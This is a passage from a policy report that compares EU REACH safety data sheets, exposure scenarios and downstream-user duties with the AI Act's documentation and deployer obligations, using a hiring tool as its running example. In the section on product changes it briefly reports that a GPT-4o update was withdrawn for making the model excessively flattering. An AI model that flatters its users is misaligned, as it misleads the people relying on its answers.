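| Protective measures | None specifically | Human oversight measures |
| Estimated exposure and risk ratio | None | Tested accuracy and robustness; results for particular groups of people, where appropriate |
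| How to check one's own conditions | None | Known circumstances that may affect performance or create risks |

The most important information missing from the middle column is the conditions under which the supplier has found a use to be safe. For the hiring tool, the entry might specify a model version identified by its date, CVs in English for office jobs, no names or dates of birth, and a recruiter who reads a sample of the rejected applications. It would then state how much lower the tool ranked older applicants than equally qualified younger ones under those conditions. An employer that received CVs in Polish would know that nobody had tested the tool for that language.

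A model provider could not write such an entry for every product somebody might build, but it could choose which uses to support, as registrants do, and write entries for the few that account for most of its sales.

Builders of high-risk systems will have another way to obtain the information. Article 25 requires them and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. How much a small software firm obtains will depend on its bargaining power, which is slight when the supplier is one of a few large model developers.

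### Three inspection results that do not make a trend

National authorities have inspected safety data sheets in joint campaigns called REACH-EN-FORCE (REF), which ECHA's Enforcement Forum coordinates. The often-cited deficiency rates are 52 per cent of sheets in REF-2, 33 per cent in REF-6 and 35 per cent in REF-11. Each campaign measured something different, so these figures do not establish that the sheets improved greatly and then stopped improving.

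| Campaign | Checked | What inspectors looked for | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF-2, 2011–12 | About 4,500 sheets at 1,181 companies, mostly makers of mixtures | Content of sections 1, 2, 3, 8 and 15 | 52% |
| REF-6, 2018 | 3,134 sheets, for mixtures only | Content of sections 2, 3, 9, 11, 12 and 16 | 33% |
| REF-11, 2023 | More than 2,500 sheets | New requirements that applied from 2023, and the quality of the content | 35% |

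The 52 per cent is probably the share of companies with deficient sheets, not the share of sheets that were deficient. ECHA's press release, *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published* (2013), and the summary of its *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* (2013) both present it as a share of sheets. But in the report's detailed results, inspectors found deficient information at 580 of the 1,112 companies whose sheets they checked, which is 52 per cent. They examined about four sheets per company, and one bad sheet may have been enough for a company to be counted as deficient. Fault rates for individual sections were between 11 and 18 per cent, so at least about 15 per cent of sheets must have had a fault, but the published figures do not show how much higher the share was. *The impact of information gaps in the supply chain on environmental exposure* (Krause, Stoesser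 and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, still cites "up to 52%" of sheets.

The REF-6 figure does refer to sheets. According to Squelch and Sumner's *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*, 1,026 out of 3,134 were faulty. But the campaign was mainly about the classification and labelling of mixtures, and according to ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019) it did not cover section 8, on exposure controls. Section 8 had the most faults in REF-2, so leaving it out probably made the result look better.

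REF-11 was stricter in two ways. Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a reprint of the agency's press release, shows that the 35 per cent includes cases where the supplier provided no sheet. Inspectors also checked requirements that had only just taken effect. Of the sheets that needed information on nanoforms (very small particles of a substance), 67 per cent lacked it. Abdulqadir Suleiman, who chaired the campaign's working group, said on ECHA's podcast that compliance seemed to be improving but that listeners should take the comparison with "a pinch of salt".

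The share of sheets found deficient depends on what inspectors check. In REF-1, they checked only whether each sheet was in the right language and had all 16 sections, and 17 per cent fell short. The share was about three times as high in REF-2, but this does not show that the sheets had got worse.

The campaigns do support a more modest conclusion, that suppliers are better at delivering the sheets than at getting the content right. In REF-11, suppliers had provided the sheet in 96 per cent of cases, but inspectors found incorrect or implausible information in 27 per cent of the sheets, including wrong hazard classifications. Maciej Baranski of ECHA said that the same basic faults had turned up in campaigns for decades. An AI regulator that only checked whether builders had received their Annex XII documentation could expect to find that most had, but would learn little about whether the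 documentation was accurate.

### Faults copied from the safety report

REF-5 focused on exposure scenarios. In 2017, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 898 inspections at companies that supplied or used registered substances. They found at least one infringement at 18 per cent of the companies. The failure rates for individual requirements were also low. For example, 8 per cent of the scenarios they checked at registrants had no measures to protect workers, and 12 per cent of the companies that sold in another EU country had not translated the extended sheet.

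These results look much better than those for safety data sheets, but the inspectors applied an easier test. They checked whether the information was present and whether the documents agreed, not whether the advice was right. National authorities also chose which companies to visit, and Poland and Germany accounted for almost a third of the inspections, so the 18 per cent figure is not an estimate for the whole market.

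While preparing material for the inspectors, ECHA's staff separately checked the quality of 50 chemical safety reports, covering 42 substances, and found serious faults that kept recurring. Some reports had no exposure assessment. Others used exposure models in situations they were not designed for, or described protective measures too vaguely to apply. Some registrants had not updated the report after the EU changed the substance's official hazard classification. In some joint registrations, several versions of the same report were in circulation. ECHA did not choose the 50 reports at random, so they show what kinds of fault occur but not how common each one is.

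These faults reached customers because registrants often copied the scenarios attached to the data sheet from the chemical safety report. Inspectors compared the two documents in 190 cases, and in 63 per cent the scenarios were identical. Copying helped companies pass the inspection, which checked whether the documents agreed, but it also meant that customers such as paint shops received text that toxicologists had written for regulators.

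Of the companies that answered the question, 77 per cent sent every customer the same set of scenarios. About a third of the sheets had more than ten scenarios attached, and a few had more than 50. Only 64 per cent of the sheets with several scenarios had a table of contents. Inspectors complained of stock phrases too general to follow, and of conditions that a customer could not verify. For example, a sheet might call for ventilation that removes 90 per cent of the vapour, which a painter has no simple way to measure.

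Many end-users did not receive a scenario. Of the 519 end-users, 24 per cent had not received an extended sheet for the hazardous substance they used, although nearly all of these had an ordinary one. By contrast, only 7 per cent of suppliers had failed to send scenarios when they should have. Some of the end-users may have bought from suppliers too small to be required to send one, but the difference suggests that some scenarios also fail to reach end-users after suppliers send them.

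The REF-5 results are the most useful of the series for AI because they show how a document can meet its formal requirements without helping the reader. A model provider that pastes parts of its system card into the documentation for builders would be doing the same as these registrants. The text would be consistent and probably accurate, but it would mostly cover the risks that worry the provider, such as cyberattacks, and not the risks of a hiring tool built on the model.

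### Scenarios that end users do not know

Inspectors can count missing documents, but researchers have to ask people to find out whether they understand the documents. Otten, Marquart and colleagues (2022) did this for the Dutch research institute TNO in *Optimizing the benefit of REACH worker exposure assessments*. They reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 21 people about 37 REACH documents, and then discussed the results in three workshops with 25 participants from ten European countries. The interviews centred on six cases at Dutch companies, which ranged from fewer than ten employees to more than a thousand.

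The participants generally found exposure scenarios too long and complex. End users hardly knew of them, partly because they mostly buy mixtures, for which the supplier does not have to attach a scenario. Knowledge of REACH declined with each step down the supply chain, and was lower in small and less technically advanced companies. End users wanted to know what to do, whichever law required it, and made no practical distinction between REACH and the separate laws on workplace safety and labelling.

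Six cases cannot show how common these problems are. The industry association Cefic paid for the study through its research programme and coordinated a monitoring team that advised on it. Cefic's members write many of the scenarios and would save work if the law allowed shorter ones. But the finding is unflattering to the companies that wrote the scenarios, and people with other interests agree. REF-5 inspectors made similar complaints, and Marko Sušnik of SMEUnited, which represents small businesses, told ECHA's podcast that extended sheets were "a bit too complicated".

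Better numbers may be hard to get. Krause and colleagues received only nine replies after contacting more than 300 industry representatives about a single substance, D4, a silicone ingredient that persists in the environment.

Otten and colleagues recommend different versions of the safety information for different readers. Experts at large companies can use the technical document, while owners of small firms need a few pages with icons, plain words and instructions that fit their workplace. The same approach would make sense for AI, because a bank may employ people who can read a hundred-page system card, but a hiring-software firm with eight staff probably does not.

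### How much AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed measurement of AI documentation. It scores large developers against 100 indicators of what they make public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

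The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about their tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model may have memorised the answers to questions that appear in both, so a builder cannot tell how well a good test score will carry over to its own product.

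The fall from 58 to 41 has some of the same problems as the REF figures. The researchers replaced many indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, states that they also made several stricter. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, but they do not explain the whole fall, because six companies scored in both years lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). Stricter indicators could account for part of those losses, but some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

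The index counts only public disclosures, but a provider can meet Article 53(1)(b) by giving documentation privately to its customers. A low score therefore does not prove that application builders are poorly informed. The researchers finished scoring before the Commission could fine model providers, so the results cannot show whether the threat of fines has had any effect.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, scored considerably higher for transparency than those that sell to consumers or to both. Business customers, including builders, may ask for more information, as a large paint maker can when it buys solvent. Signatories of the Code of Practice also scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly on matters such as usage policies, but they may have been more open before they signed.

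A newer review by the non-profit Partnership on AI, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), looks at what happens after models are released. It covers 13 model providers and describes their progress as uneven. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it measures four practices, one of which is sharing information about how people use the models. Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately. Builders may benefit from this, but outsiders will find it harder to check what the builders receive.

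### When the product changes after delivery

If a toxicologist discovers a new hazard in a solvent, the supplier must change the safety data sheet, but the solvent stays the same. An AI provider that runs a model on its own computers may replace the model itself overnight, and the builder's tool will then behave differently although the builder has done nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A subtler change in a hiring tool, such as a stronger preference for confident wording, could alter the ranking of candidates without anybody noticing.

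Many providers offer dated versions of a model, which a builder can keep using until the provider retires them. This gives the builder time to test the replacement, but every retirement still forces the builder to move to a model that needs new testing in its product.

The AI Act requires model providers to keep their documentation up to date, but Article 53(1)(b) does not require them to send the new version to existing customers, as REACH does for customers of the past 12 months. Signatories of the Code commit to revising the documentation when they update a model and to keeping old versions for ten years after the model's release. If the provider shared those old versions, a builder could use them to work out what had changed.

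Providers of hosted models would find a duty to notify easier to meet than solvent makers do. The provider has an account for every builder that connects to its model, while a solvent maker often depends on distributors to pass on a new sheet. In REF-11, about 19 per cent of suppliers had no routine for sending out updated sheets, and ChemRadar's *ECHA Holds Webinar on SDS Inspection Findings* puts non-compliance with the update rule at 21 per cent. Otten and colleagues found that updates sometimes were not passed on even within a single large company.

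The timing would have to differ for AI, however. REACH requires an update after the supplier learns something new, and the supplier could not send one sooner. A model provider knows about a planned change in advance, and a builder that hears of it only afterwards has already been selling an untested product. A rule for AI would therefore need a notice period before the change, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

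Digital data sheets could help with updates and length. Otten and colleagues recommend that suppliers send sheets and scenarios as structured files, so that software can pick out what each reader needs and replace outdated entries automatically. This works only if companies use the same fields and phrases. Unlike the data sheet, the exposure scenario has no binding format, and the REF-5 report recommended that the European Commission consider creating one. When inspectors asked in 2017, only 12 per cent of 464 suppliers used the shared catalogue of standard phrases, although many tools for writing scenarios were still new then.

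Structured files would suit model documentation even better, since builders already connect to the model through software. A builder's system could detect a new version number, compare the new documentation with the old, and rerun its own tests before any employer used the updated tool. But automation also spreads mistakes. According to ChemRadar's summary of the REF-11 findings, machine-translated data sheets can omit critical hazards, putting workers who rely on them at risk.

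## The customer's duty to check its own use

An exposure scenario protects a painter only if its conditions match those in the workshop. Under Article 37(4) of REACH, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Article 37*, a downstream user must write its own chemical safety report if it works outside the scenario's conditions or uses the substance in a way its supplier advises against. The customer must therefore generally assess any use that the supplier has not assessed. The preamble, also on reachonline.eu, describes the aim as "a chain of responsibilities".

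### Comparing the scenario with the workshop

ECHA's *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016) explains how to make the comparison. A company lists what it does with the substance and looks for each use in section 1.2 of the safety data sheet and in the titles of the attached scenarios. If it finds the use, it compares details such as the strength of the product, the hours of work, the ventilation and the protective equipment. A paint maker does this both for the mixing in its own plant and for the ways it expects customers to use the paint. If everything matches, it keeps a record for inspectors and passes the conditions on.

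A company can fail this comparison even if it has good reason to think its practice is safe. In one of the guide's examples, a supplier recommends that consumers wear gloves when using a two-part glue. The glue maker believes gloves make people clumsier with such tiny amounts, and so more likely to get glue on their skin. Its product falls outside the scenario until it supplies gloves or persuades the supplier to write a new scenario. But a different measure can pass. A coating company may use filters that remove 99 per cent of a pollutant instead of the scenario's wet scrubbers, which remove 95 per cent, because it burns the used filters and so does not move the pollution elsewhere.

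Suppose the exposure scenario for a solvent in car paint requires regular training. Car factories usually provide it, but the paint maker cannot check whether one-person repair shops do. The paint maker can print the requirement in its own data sheet and leave the shops responsible for the training, or it can change the paint so that it needs less care, for instance by using less solvent. Printing the requirement is cheaper, but a safer paint also protects painters who never read the data sheet.

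### Five ways to deal with a mismatch

Suppose the body shop sprays in a closed garage without a mask, for which the supplier's invented figures gave a risk ratio of 4.7. ECHA's guide offers five options:

- ask the supplier to assess the use and provide a scenario for it;
- adopt the supplier's conditions, here by buying the right mask or installing a booth;
- replace the substance or the activity with something safer, such as a water-based lacquer;
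- find another supplier whose scenario covers the use;
- write a chemical safety report of its own.

The supplier has already calculated that this use is unsafe, so asking it again would achieve little. Another supplier would probably reach the same answer, because companies that register the same substance normally share their hazard data. An honest report by the shop would also show that the use is unsafe. The shop's remaining options are the mask, the booth or a different lacquer, and any of these would achieve the law's purpose without anyone writing a report.

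Writing a report makes sense when the customer's conditions are unusual but probably safe. According to ECHA's *About a downstream user chemical safety report (DU CSR)*, the customer compares exposure with a limit, as a registrant does, but for its actual conditions. It can normally rely on the supplier's hazard data, so most of the work is measuring or modelling exposure in its workplace, which it knows better than the supplier does.

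The company keeps the report and sends ECHA only a notice that names the substance and the supplier and briefly describes the use. Under *Article 39 Application of downstream user obligations* (2011), it must send the notice within six months of receiving a safety data sheet with a registration number, and finish the report within twelve.

A company does not have to write a report if any of these exemptions applies:

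- the product does not require a safety data sheet;
- the supplier did not have to write a chemical safety report, for example because it registered less than 10 tonnes a year;
- the company uses less than one tonne of the product a year in total;
- it applies or recommends conditions at least as strict as those in the scenario;
- the substance makes up less than a set share of a mixture;
- the company uses the substance for product or process research and controls the risks.

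The one-tonne exemption matters most to small workshops. A shop that uses 900 kilograms a year does not have to write a report, even for a use its supplier advises against. It must still consider the risks, control them and notify ECHA that it is relying on the exemption. Otten and colleagues found that small companies knew least about REACH, so the formal check is weakest for the customers most likely to need it.

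reachonline.eu's *Article 38* contains a further exception, for small uses by larger companies. A company that uses five tonnes of a solvent, but only half a tonne in a way the scenario does not cover, must write a report but need not notify ECHA. The agency's count of notices is therefore lower than the number of reports companies ought to have written.

### Scaling

Small differences do not always need a report. Companies can sometimes use "scaling", a calculation that offsets a worse condition against a better one. ECHA's guide prints the factors from ECETOC TRA, a widely used exposure model. They include these:

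| Share of substance in the product | Factor | Time per day | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | 1 | Over 4 hours | 1 |
| 5 to 25% | 0.6 | 1 to 4 hours | 0.6 |
| 1 to 5% | 0.2 | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 0.2 |
| Under 1% | 0.1 | Under 15 minutes | 0.1 |

Suppose the body shop also cleans car panels with a degreaser that contains the solvent. The supplier's scenario covers degreasers with up to 5 per cent solvent, used all day, and gives a risk ratio of 0.7 for breathing the vapour. The shop's degreaser contains 20 per cent. To scale the ratio, the shop multiplies the factors for each set of conditions and compares the products:

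*new ratio = scenario's ratio × (shop's combined factor ÷ scenario's combined factor)*

| | Scenario | Shop, 45 minutes a day | Shop, 3 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for concentration | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Factor for time | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Combined factor | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Risk ratio for air | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.26 |

At 45 minutes a day, the shorter exposure more than makes up for the stronger product, so the scenario still covers the shop's use, but at three hours a day it does not. The shop would have to check skin contact separately.

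The factors are coarse. Raising the concentration from 5 to 6 per cent triples the estimate, but raising it from 6 to 24 per cent leaves it unchanged. In one of ECHA's examples, a company sells a metalworking fluid containing 25 per cent of a substance, but the scenario only covers concentrations up to 10 per cent. ECHA suggests in its guide that a shorter exposure might compensate. With these factors, no compensation is needed, because both concentrations are in the same band and give the same estimate.

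A company can also use scaling only if its supplier has provided a method, and only for effects that ECHA says can be assessed quantitatively, which excludes carcinogens with no known safe dose. In another example in the guide, a maker of construction chemicals has ventilation that removes half the dust, where the scenario requires 90 per cent, but its workers do the task for less than an hour instead of a full shift. The shorter time cuts their exposure to a fifth, so with half the dust removed it falls to a tenth, which is what the scenario allows. The company's own measurements also show that its workers' exposure is below the limits. Without a scaling method from the supplier, the company must still take one of the five options, though its measurements would support a report of its own.

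An AI equivalent might let an employer offset a less accurate hiring tool with closer human review. The AI Act provides no factors for calculating how much extra review would be enough. They would be hard to derive, because a recruiter who reads twice as many rejected applications will not necessarily catch twice as many mistakes.

### Why so few companies report an uncovered use

Between May 2011 and December 2018, ECHA received 1,132 downstream user reports, as it calls the notices, from 422 legal entities. That is the latest total in ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports*. In 968 of them the company announced its own chemical safety report, and in 158 it relied on the one-tonne exemption. The total was 313 at the end of 2013, according to the earlier *Overview of downstream user reports*, so the pace increased after that. But a few companies file many of the notices. In the second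 half of 2018, five Italian companies sent 43 of the EU's 177 notices, and four Spanish companies sent 36.

The Downstream Users of Chemicals Co-ordination Group (DUCC), an alliance of trade associations for companies that make mixtures, says in its *Use exposure study* (2023) that its associations represent more than 9,000 companies. These companies are only some of the downstream users in the EU.

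This is partly because scenarios are broad. According to ECHA's guide, a scenario for "industrial formulation" covers mixing at any industrial site that meets the conditions, even if the scenario's title does not mention the product. In the REF-5 inspections of 2017, 98 per cent of end-users said the scenarios they had received were relevant to their use, and three-quarters had applied the conditions unchanged. The rest said they had used scaling.

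Exemptions and the other four options also keep the number of reports down, and ECHA mostly has no record of their use. For example, a body shop can solve the problem by buying a mask, without telling anyone. In DUCC (2022), a survey with 64 responses, one respondent wrote that most of its members had "(almost) no reporting obligations at the moment" and often did not keep track of volumes. The comment supports the idea that many companies are exempt, but a company that does not track volumes cannot be sure that it uses less than a tonne.

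The inspections suggest that neglect is also part of the explanation. ECHA's REF-5 report states that 10 per cent of 364 end-users, or about 36 companies, were working outside the conditions in their scenarios. Only one had written its own report for that reason. The inspectors did not choose companies at random, and some of the other 35 or so may have been exempt, still within the deadline or waiting for an answer from their supplier, but it is unlikely that all of them were. Of the end-users that had received no scenario, 92 per cent had not asked their supplier why, although some may not have been entitled to one.

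The companies that notify ECHA are probably the careful ones. In 1,076 of the 1,132 notices, the company gave as a reason that its supplier had not covered the use despite being told about it. In REF-5, by contrast, most companies with an unlisted use had not told their supplier.

Checking can also be a lot of work. One company in the DUCC survey estimated that it changed 100 to 200 formulas a month, mostly because of raw material shortages, and any of these changes could push a concentration past the limit in a scenario. DUCC has an interest in stressing the burden, because the survey was about a European Commission idea to make downstream users report far more. Still, application builders face a similar burden whenever they change their instructions to a model or the provider replaces the model.

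ECHA cannot tell from the number of notices whether most companies comply or most never check. An AI regulator that relied on notices from builders and deployers would have the same problem, and would need to send inspectors to a random sample of those companies.

### What builders and employers must do under the AI Act

Unlike a paint maker, the builder of a high-risk system must assess it in full even if the use matches its supplier's documentation. It must also draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system, as *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. If the system is not high-risk, the builder has none of these duties, however much the system's use differs from those the model provider intended.

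Deployers are closer to the body shop, since they must follow their supplier's instructions. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, an employer using a high-risk hiring tool must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool to help make decisions about them.

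Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer that has reason to think the tool may be dangerous even when used as instructed must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority. Article 37 of REACH has no matching duty to stop and alert an authority. However, Article 26 does not let the employer justify departing from the instructions. If the software firm has approved its tool only for CVs in English, an employer that uses it for CVs in Polish breaks the rule even if its own tests show equally good results. The employer can ask the firm to extend the instructions, but it cannot rely on its own assessment instead, as a body shop can under REACH.

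That strictness makes sense for a small employer, which could not test the tool properly anyway, but less sense for a bank with its own data scientists.

Anyone, including a customer, who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). An employer would do this by setting up a general office chatbot to rank job applicants. Article 25 does not make clear whether a single recruiter who pastes in twenty CVs has changed the chatbot's purpose or only misused it.

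Under REACH, a body shop that finds a new use for a solvent remains a downstream user. It has to write at most one report, and it can start from the supplier's hazard data. An employer that turns a chatbot into a high-risk system, however, takes on all the duties of a manufacturer. The original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

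Customers may not realise that they have duties. A consultant writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that many deployers dismiss Article 26 as "the vendor's job". The consultant sells help with preparing for the AI Act and gives no figures, but the attitude would fit what inspectors found among users of chemicals.

### The hiring tool inside and outside the stated uses

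Suppose the model provider's documentation lists ranking CVs for a human recruiter as an intended task, and the hiring-software firm builds a tool to do that. A paint maker in the same position would file a note and pass on the supplier's conditions. The software firm must still assess its whole tool, for instance on the kinds of CV its customers receive. Staying within the stated uses helps because the provider may already have evidence about CVs, which the firm can request when negotiating the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

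Suppose the documentation mentions only customer service and drafting text. The firm's duties under the AI Act stay the same, because they depend on the tool's purpose. But its practical choices resemble ECHA's five options. It can ask the provider to test the model for recruitment, or choose a model whose provider has done so. It can limit its product to drafting job advertisements, or rank candidates with a simpler program that does not use a language model. Or it can go ahead and gather all the evidence itself.

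Checking its own use is harder for a software firm that builds on an AI model than for a body shop. The shop can hire a specialist to measure vapour and compare the result with the supplier's no-effect level. The software firm gets no such figure from its supplier, so it must look for faults in the model as well as in its own product, usually without access to the training data.

| Customer's situation | REACH | AI Act, high-risk system |
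|---|---|---|
| Within the supplier's stated use | Keep a record and pass on the conditions | Builder assesses the whole system |
| Slightly outside it | Scaling, if the supplier provides a method | Same duties for the builder |
| Well outside it | One of the five options | Same duties, probably with less evidence from the supplier |
| Deployer departs from the instructions | Own report, unless exempt | No route to justify it |

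Each law covers risks that the other misses. A hiring tool used as the model provider intended can still discriminate, so the AI Act is right to require an assessment of the tool itself. But a chatbot that advises gardeners on mixing pesticides falls outside the Act's listed areas, so its builder need not assess it as a high-risk system, even if the model's documentation doesn't mention such a use. A rule modelled on Article 37 would require the builder to identify and address that gap. The rule would work only if model providers gave more precise descriptions of the uses they had tested than they do now.

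### When the supplier objects to the use

If a registrant assesses a customer's use under REACH and cannot support it for health or environmental reasons, it must give those reasons in writing to the customer and to ECHA. It must also include them in the safety information whenever it supplies that customer. The customer may still go ahead if its own report shows that the use is safe. Companies seldom take this route, giving a use advised against as a reason in only 32 of the 1,132 notices.

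A customer's right to write its own report does not oblige a supplier to sell it the substance. *Uses and Exposure Scenarios*, a guide from the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, says that a registrant may find it uneconomical to write a scenario for a particular use, and should then not supply the substance for that use. The customer can try another supplier of the same substance, and it can use up its existing stock.

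A model provider can forbid hiring decisions in its terms of use. It does not have to explain the ban, which may reflect a poor test result, fear of lawsuits or a wish to avoid bad publicity. The software firm could lose access to a hosted model the same day, however good its own assessment was. Another provider might allow the use, but its model is a different product, and the firm would have to repeat its tests. A provider that publishes a model for download is closer to the solvent maker's position, because it cannot take back the copies its customers already have.

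Some uses justify an absolute ban. REACH assumes that a customer who assesses its own use wants to protect its workers and neighbours. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is the source of the danger, so nobody should accept that person's safety assessment.

Hiring is different, because a careful firm might have better evidence about its tool than the model provider has. Yet the exception in Article 25 gives the provider of a general chatbot a reason to prohibit every high-risk use, since it then owes no help to a customer that goes ahead anyway. The exception covers AI systems, and the rule on written agreements with model suppliers has no equivalent. Even so, a provider that bans the use of its model for hiring is unlikely to sign an agreement to support that use.

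Lawmakers could borrow REACH's duty to give reasons without forcing providers to support every use. A provider that prohibited using its model for hiring would have to state whether it had found a fault, had never tested the model for that purpose, or did not want the business. If the provider had found that the model scored older applicants lower, every firm using the model to assess people would need to know. If the provider had never tested the model for hiring, a firm building on it could offer to run a test.

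## Information sent back to the supplier

A customer that tests a product in its own workshop may learn something its supplier does not know. The Health and Safety Authority, Ireland's chemicals regulator, explains in *Information in the Supply Chain* that REACH gives customers the right to tell a supplier how they use a substance. REACH also requires them to report new information about the substance's hazards and any doubts about the recommended safety measures.

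### Telling the supplier about a use

Under Article 37(2), a body shop can ask its supplier in writing to cover a particular use. A brief description is the legal minimum, but the shop must give enough detail for the supplier to write an exposure scenario. ECHA's guidance suggests including details such as how long and how often people work with the substance, its concentration, the ventilation, the gloves and masks used, and any exposure measurements. For a registered substance, the supplier must respond within a month or by the next delivery, whichever is later.

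A distributor that receives such a request must forward it without delay. A paint maker can forward it or assess the use itself. If the supplier concludes that the use is unsafe, the customer can send more details, because the supplier may not have known about a fan or filter at the customer's site. A customer that wants to keep its process secret does not have to tell the supplier anything, but must then write its own chemical safety report if the law requires one.

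Individual letters work badly when a solvent has thousands of users. In *Supply chain communication*, a set of slides for an ECHA webinar, Carton de Tournai (2017) lists the problems registrants had met. Customers described the same use in different ways and formats, and often left out figures that the exposure software needed. Registrants then had to make decisions about work they did not understand, and two registrants of the same substance could decide differently.

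### Use maps

Trade associations therefore collect this information from their members and publish it as a "use map", which describes a sector's typical uses and working conditions in a standard format. ECHA keeps the maps in a public library. Registrants pick the uses relevant to their substance, enter the working conditions into their assessment, and send the resulting advice down the supply chain in exposure scenarios.

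The map from CEPE, the European association of paint and ink makers, is meant to cover most typical uses of coatings and inks. One entry is for spraying paint, such as radiator paint, indoors from an aerosol can. The entry applies to every substance in consumer spray paints sold for that purpose and refers the registrant to a standard set of exposure conditions.

Standard conditions also simplify the arithmetic, as CEPE explained in slides on ECHA's website. If the setting, hours and protective measures are fixed, substances that evaporate about equally easily give the same estimated exposure, and the risk ratio depends only on the no-effect level. In the invented solvent example, a painter in a ventilated booth breathes in 12 milligrams per cubic metre. Any similar solvent with a no-effect level above that would have a risk ratio for air below 1, and its registrant would not need to contact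 any body shops. More toxic substances may need a lower concentration in the paint. For the most toxic, the standard conditions may not be enough, in which case somebody has to do a more detailed assessment.

The maps have two weaknesses. They describe typical uses, so a company with an unusual process must still write to its supplier. They also depend on trade associations, and participants in the TNO workshops that Otten and colleagues ran said the members of these associations are usually large companies. Small companies, which most need somebody to speak for them, are the least likely to be members.

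REACH also does not require registrants to use the maps. At a 2015 workshop that ECHA reported on, industry representatives called them the most efficient way to report uses, but wanted clear signals from registrants that the work would be worthwhile. Otten and colleagues found later claims that tools for sending information up the supply chain worked well, but the claims came from the people involved, not from independent studies.

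Makers of recruitment software could draw up a similar map for AI. It might list the languages of the CVs, the usual number of applicants per job, and the share of rejected applications that a recruiter reads. A model provider could then test its model once under those conditions, instead of answering each software firm separately.

### Reporting hazards and doubts

Suppose the safety data sheet says that a type of glove resists the solvent for eight hours, but a painter's gloves soften after two. The body shop must report this under Article 34, reproduced in *Duty to communicate information on substances and mixtures up the supply chain* (2020). Every company in the chain must report to the one directly above it, so the shop tells the wholesaler, the wholesaler tells the paint maker, and the paint maker tells the solvent maker. The solvent maker must then correct its data sheet and send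 the new version to its recent customers, which could protect thousands of other painters.

Companies must report new information about hazards for any use, but doubts about safety measures only for uses the supplier has identified. A shop that sprays in a way no supplier has covered therefore has no duty to report that its mask did not work, although it may be working in the most dangerous conditions.

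Companies send these reports to their suppliers, and Article 34 does not require a copy for ECHA, so the agency cannot count them as it counts downstream user notices. However, a downstream user must notify ECHA if it classifies a substance's hazards differently from all its suppliers, and by the end of 2018 only three of the 1,132 notices in ECHA's overview gave this reason. Customers may nearly always agree with their suppliers' classifications, or they may simply copy them. An employee of one large company told Otten and colleagues that the company had to adjust its own classification when it turned out to differ from the supplier's.

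### Why so little information comes back

Otten and colleagues asked recipients of safety documents in interviews whether they understood the documents, and asked senders whether they had checked that recipients did. Most answers were no. Recipients could hardly ever comment or ask questions, even when the sender was another department of the same company. The researchers concluded that feedback was irregular and that nobody had organised it.

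One registrant blamed incentives, because customers would have to measure and describe sensitive processes "without them getting anything in return". The registrant said this created "an impregnable membrane" between customers and their suppliers. Registrants therefore had to guess how people used a substance, and to balance accuracy against the work of writing thousands of scenarios.

Companies also blamed one another. Paint makers and end users complained that suppliers sent poor information. Registrants admitted that some suppliers were "cowboys", but said their own information was good and customers lacked the skill to use it. The researchers interviewed only two registrants, so these views may not be typical of registrants. Such a dispute could last because the two sides may never meet in a long supply chain. Some workshop participants said registrants sometimes did not know who bought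 their products.

In a workshop poll, participants from several countries rated how far they recognised certain problems. Lack of feedback averaged 3.5 out of 5, but scores ranged from 1 to 5, so some participants had seen feedback work. Overly complex exposure scenarios scored 4.3.

One obstacle the study lists is that REACH allows feedback but does not require it. That is true for information about uses, but Article 34 requires firms to report hazards and doubts. Specialists who spent several workshops on the subject overlooked this duty, so a body shop is unlikely to know about it.

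In their notices to ECHA, downstream users also give confidentiality and the burden of communicating as reasons for not informing their suppliers. By the end of 2015, they had cited confidentiality 78 times and the burden 94 times, according to ECHA's *Overview of downstream user reports July-December 2015*. By the end of 2018, they had cited the burden 183 times. A company can give several reasons in one notice, so these counts are not shares of the total, and they leave out companies that told neither their supplier nor ECHA.

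But by far the most common reason was that the customer had told its supplier about the use and the supplier had not covered it. Encouraging customers to report their uses would not have helped these companies. Workshop participants suggested a standard letter for requests and replies. They also suggested some reward for registrants that update their safety reports in response, which would address the more common problem.

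### What the AI Act sends upwards

The AI Act has more formal channels than REACH, but most of them lead to an authority.

| Article | Who reports | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Application builder, and the authority if there is danger | Performance, risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Deployers and other sources | Application builder, which must collect and analyse the data | How the high-risk system performs throughout its life |
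| 73 | Builder of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Serious incidents |
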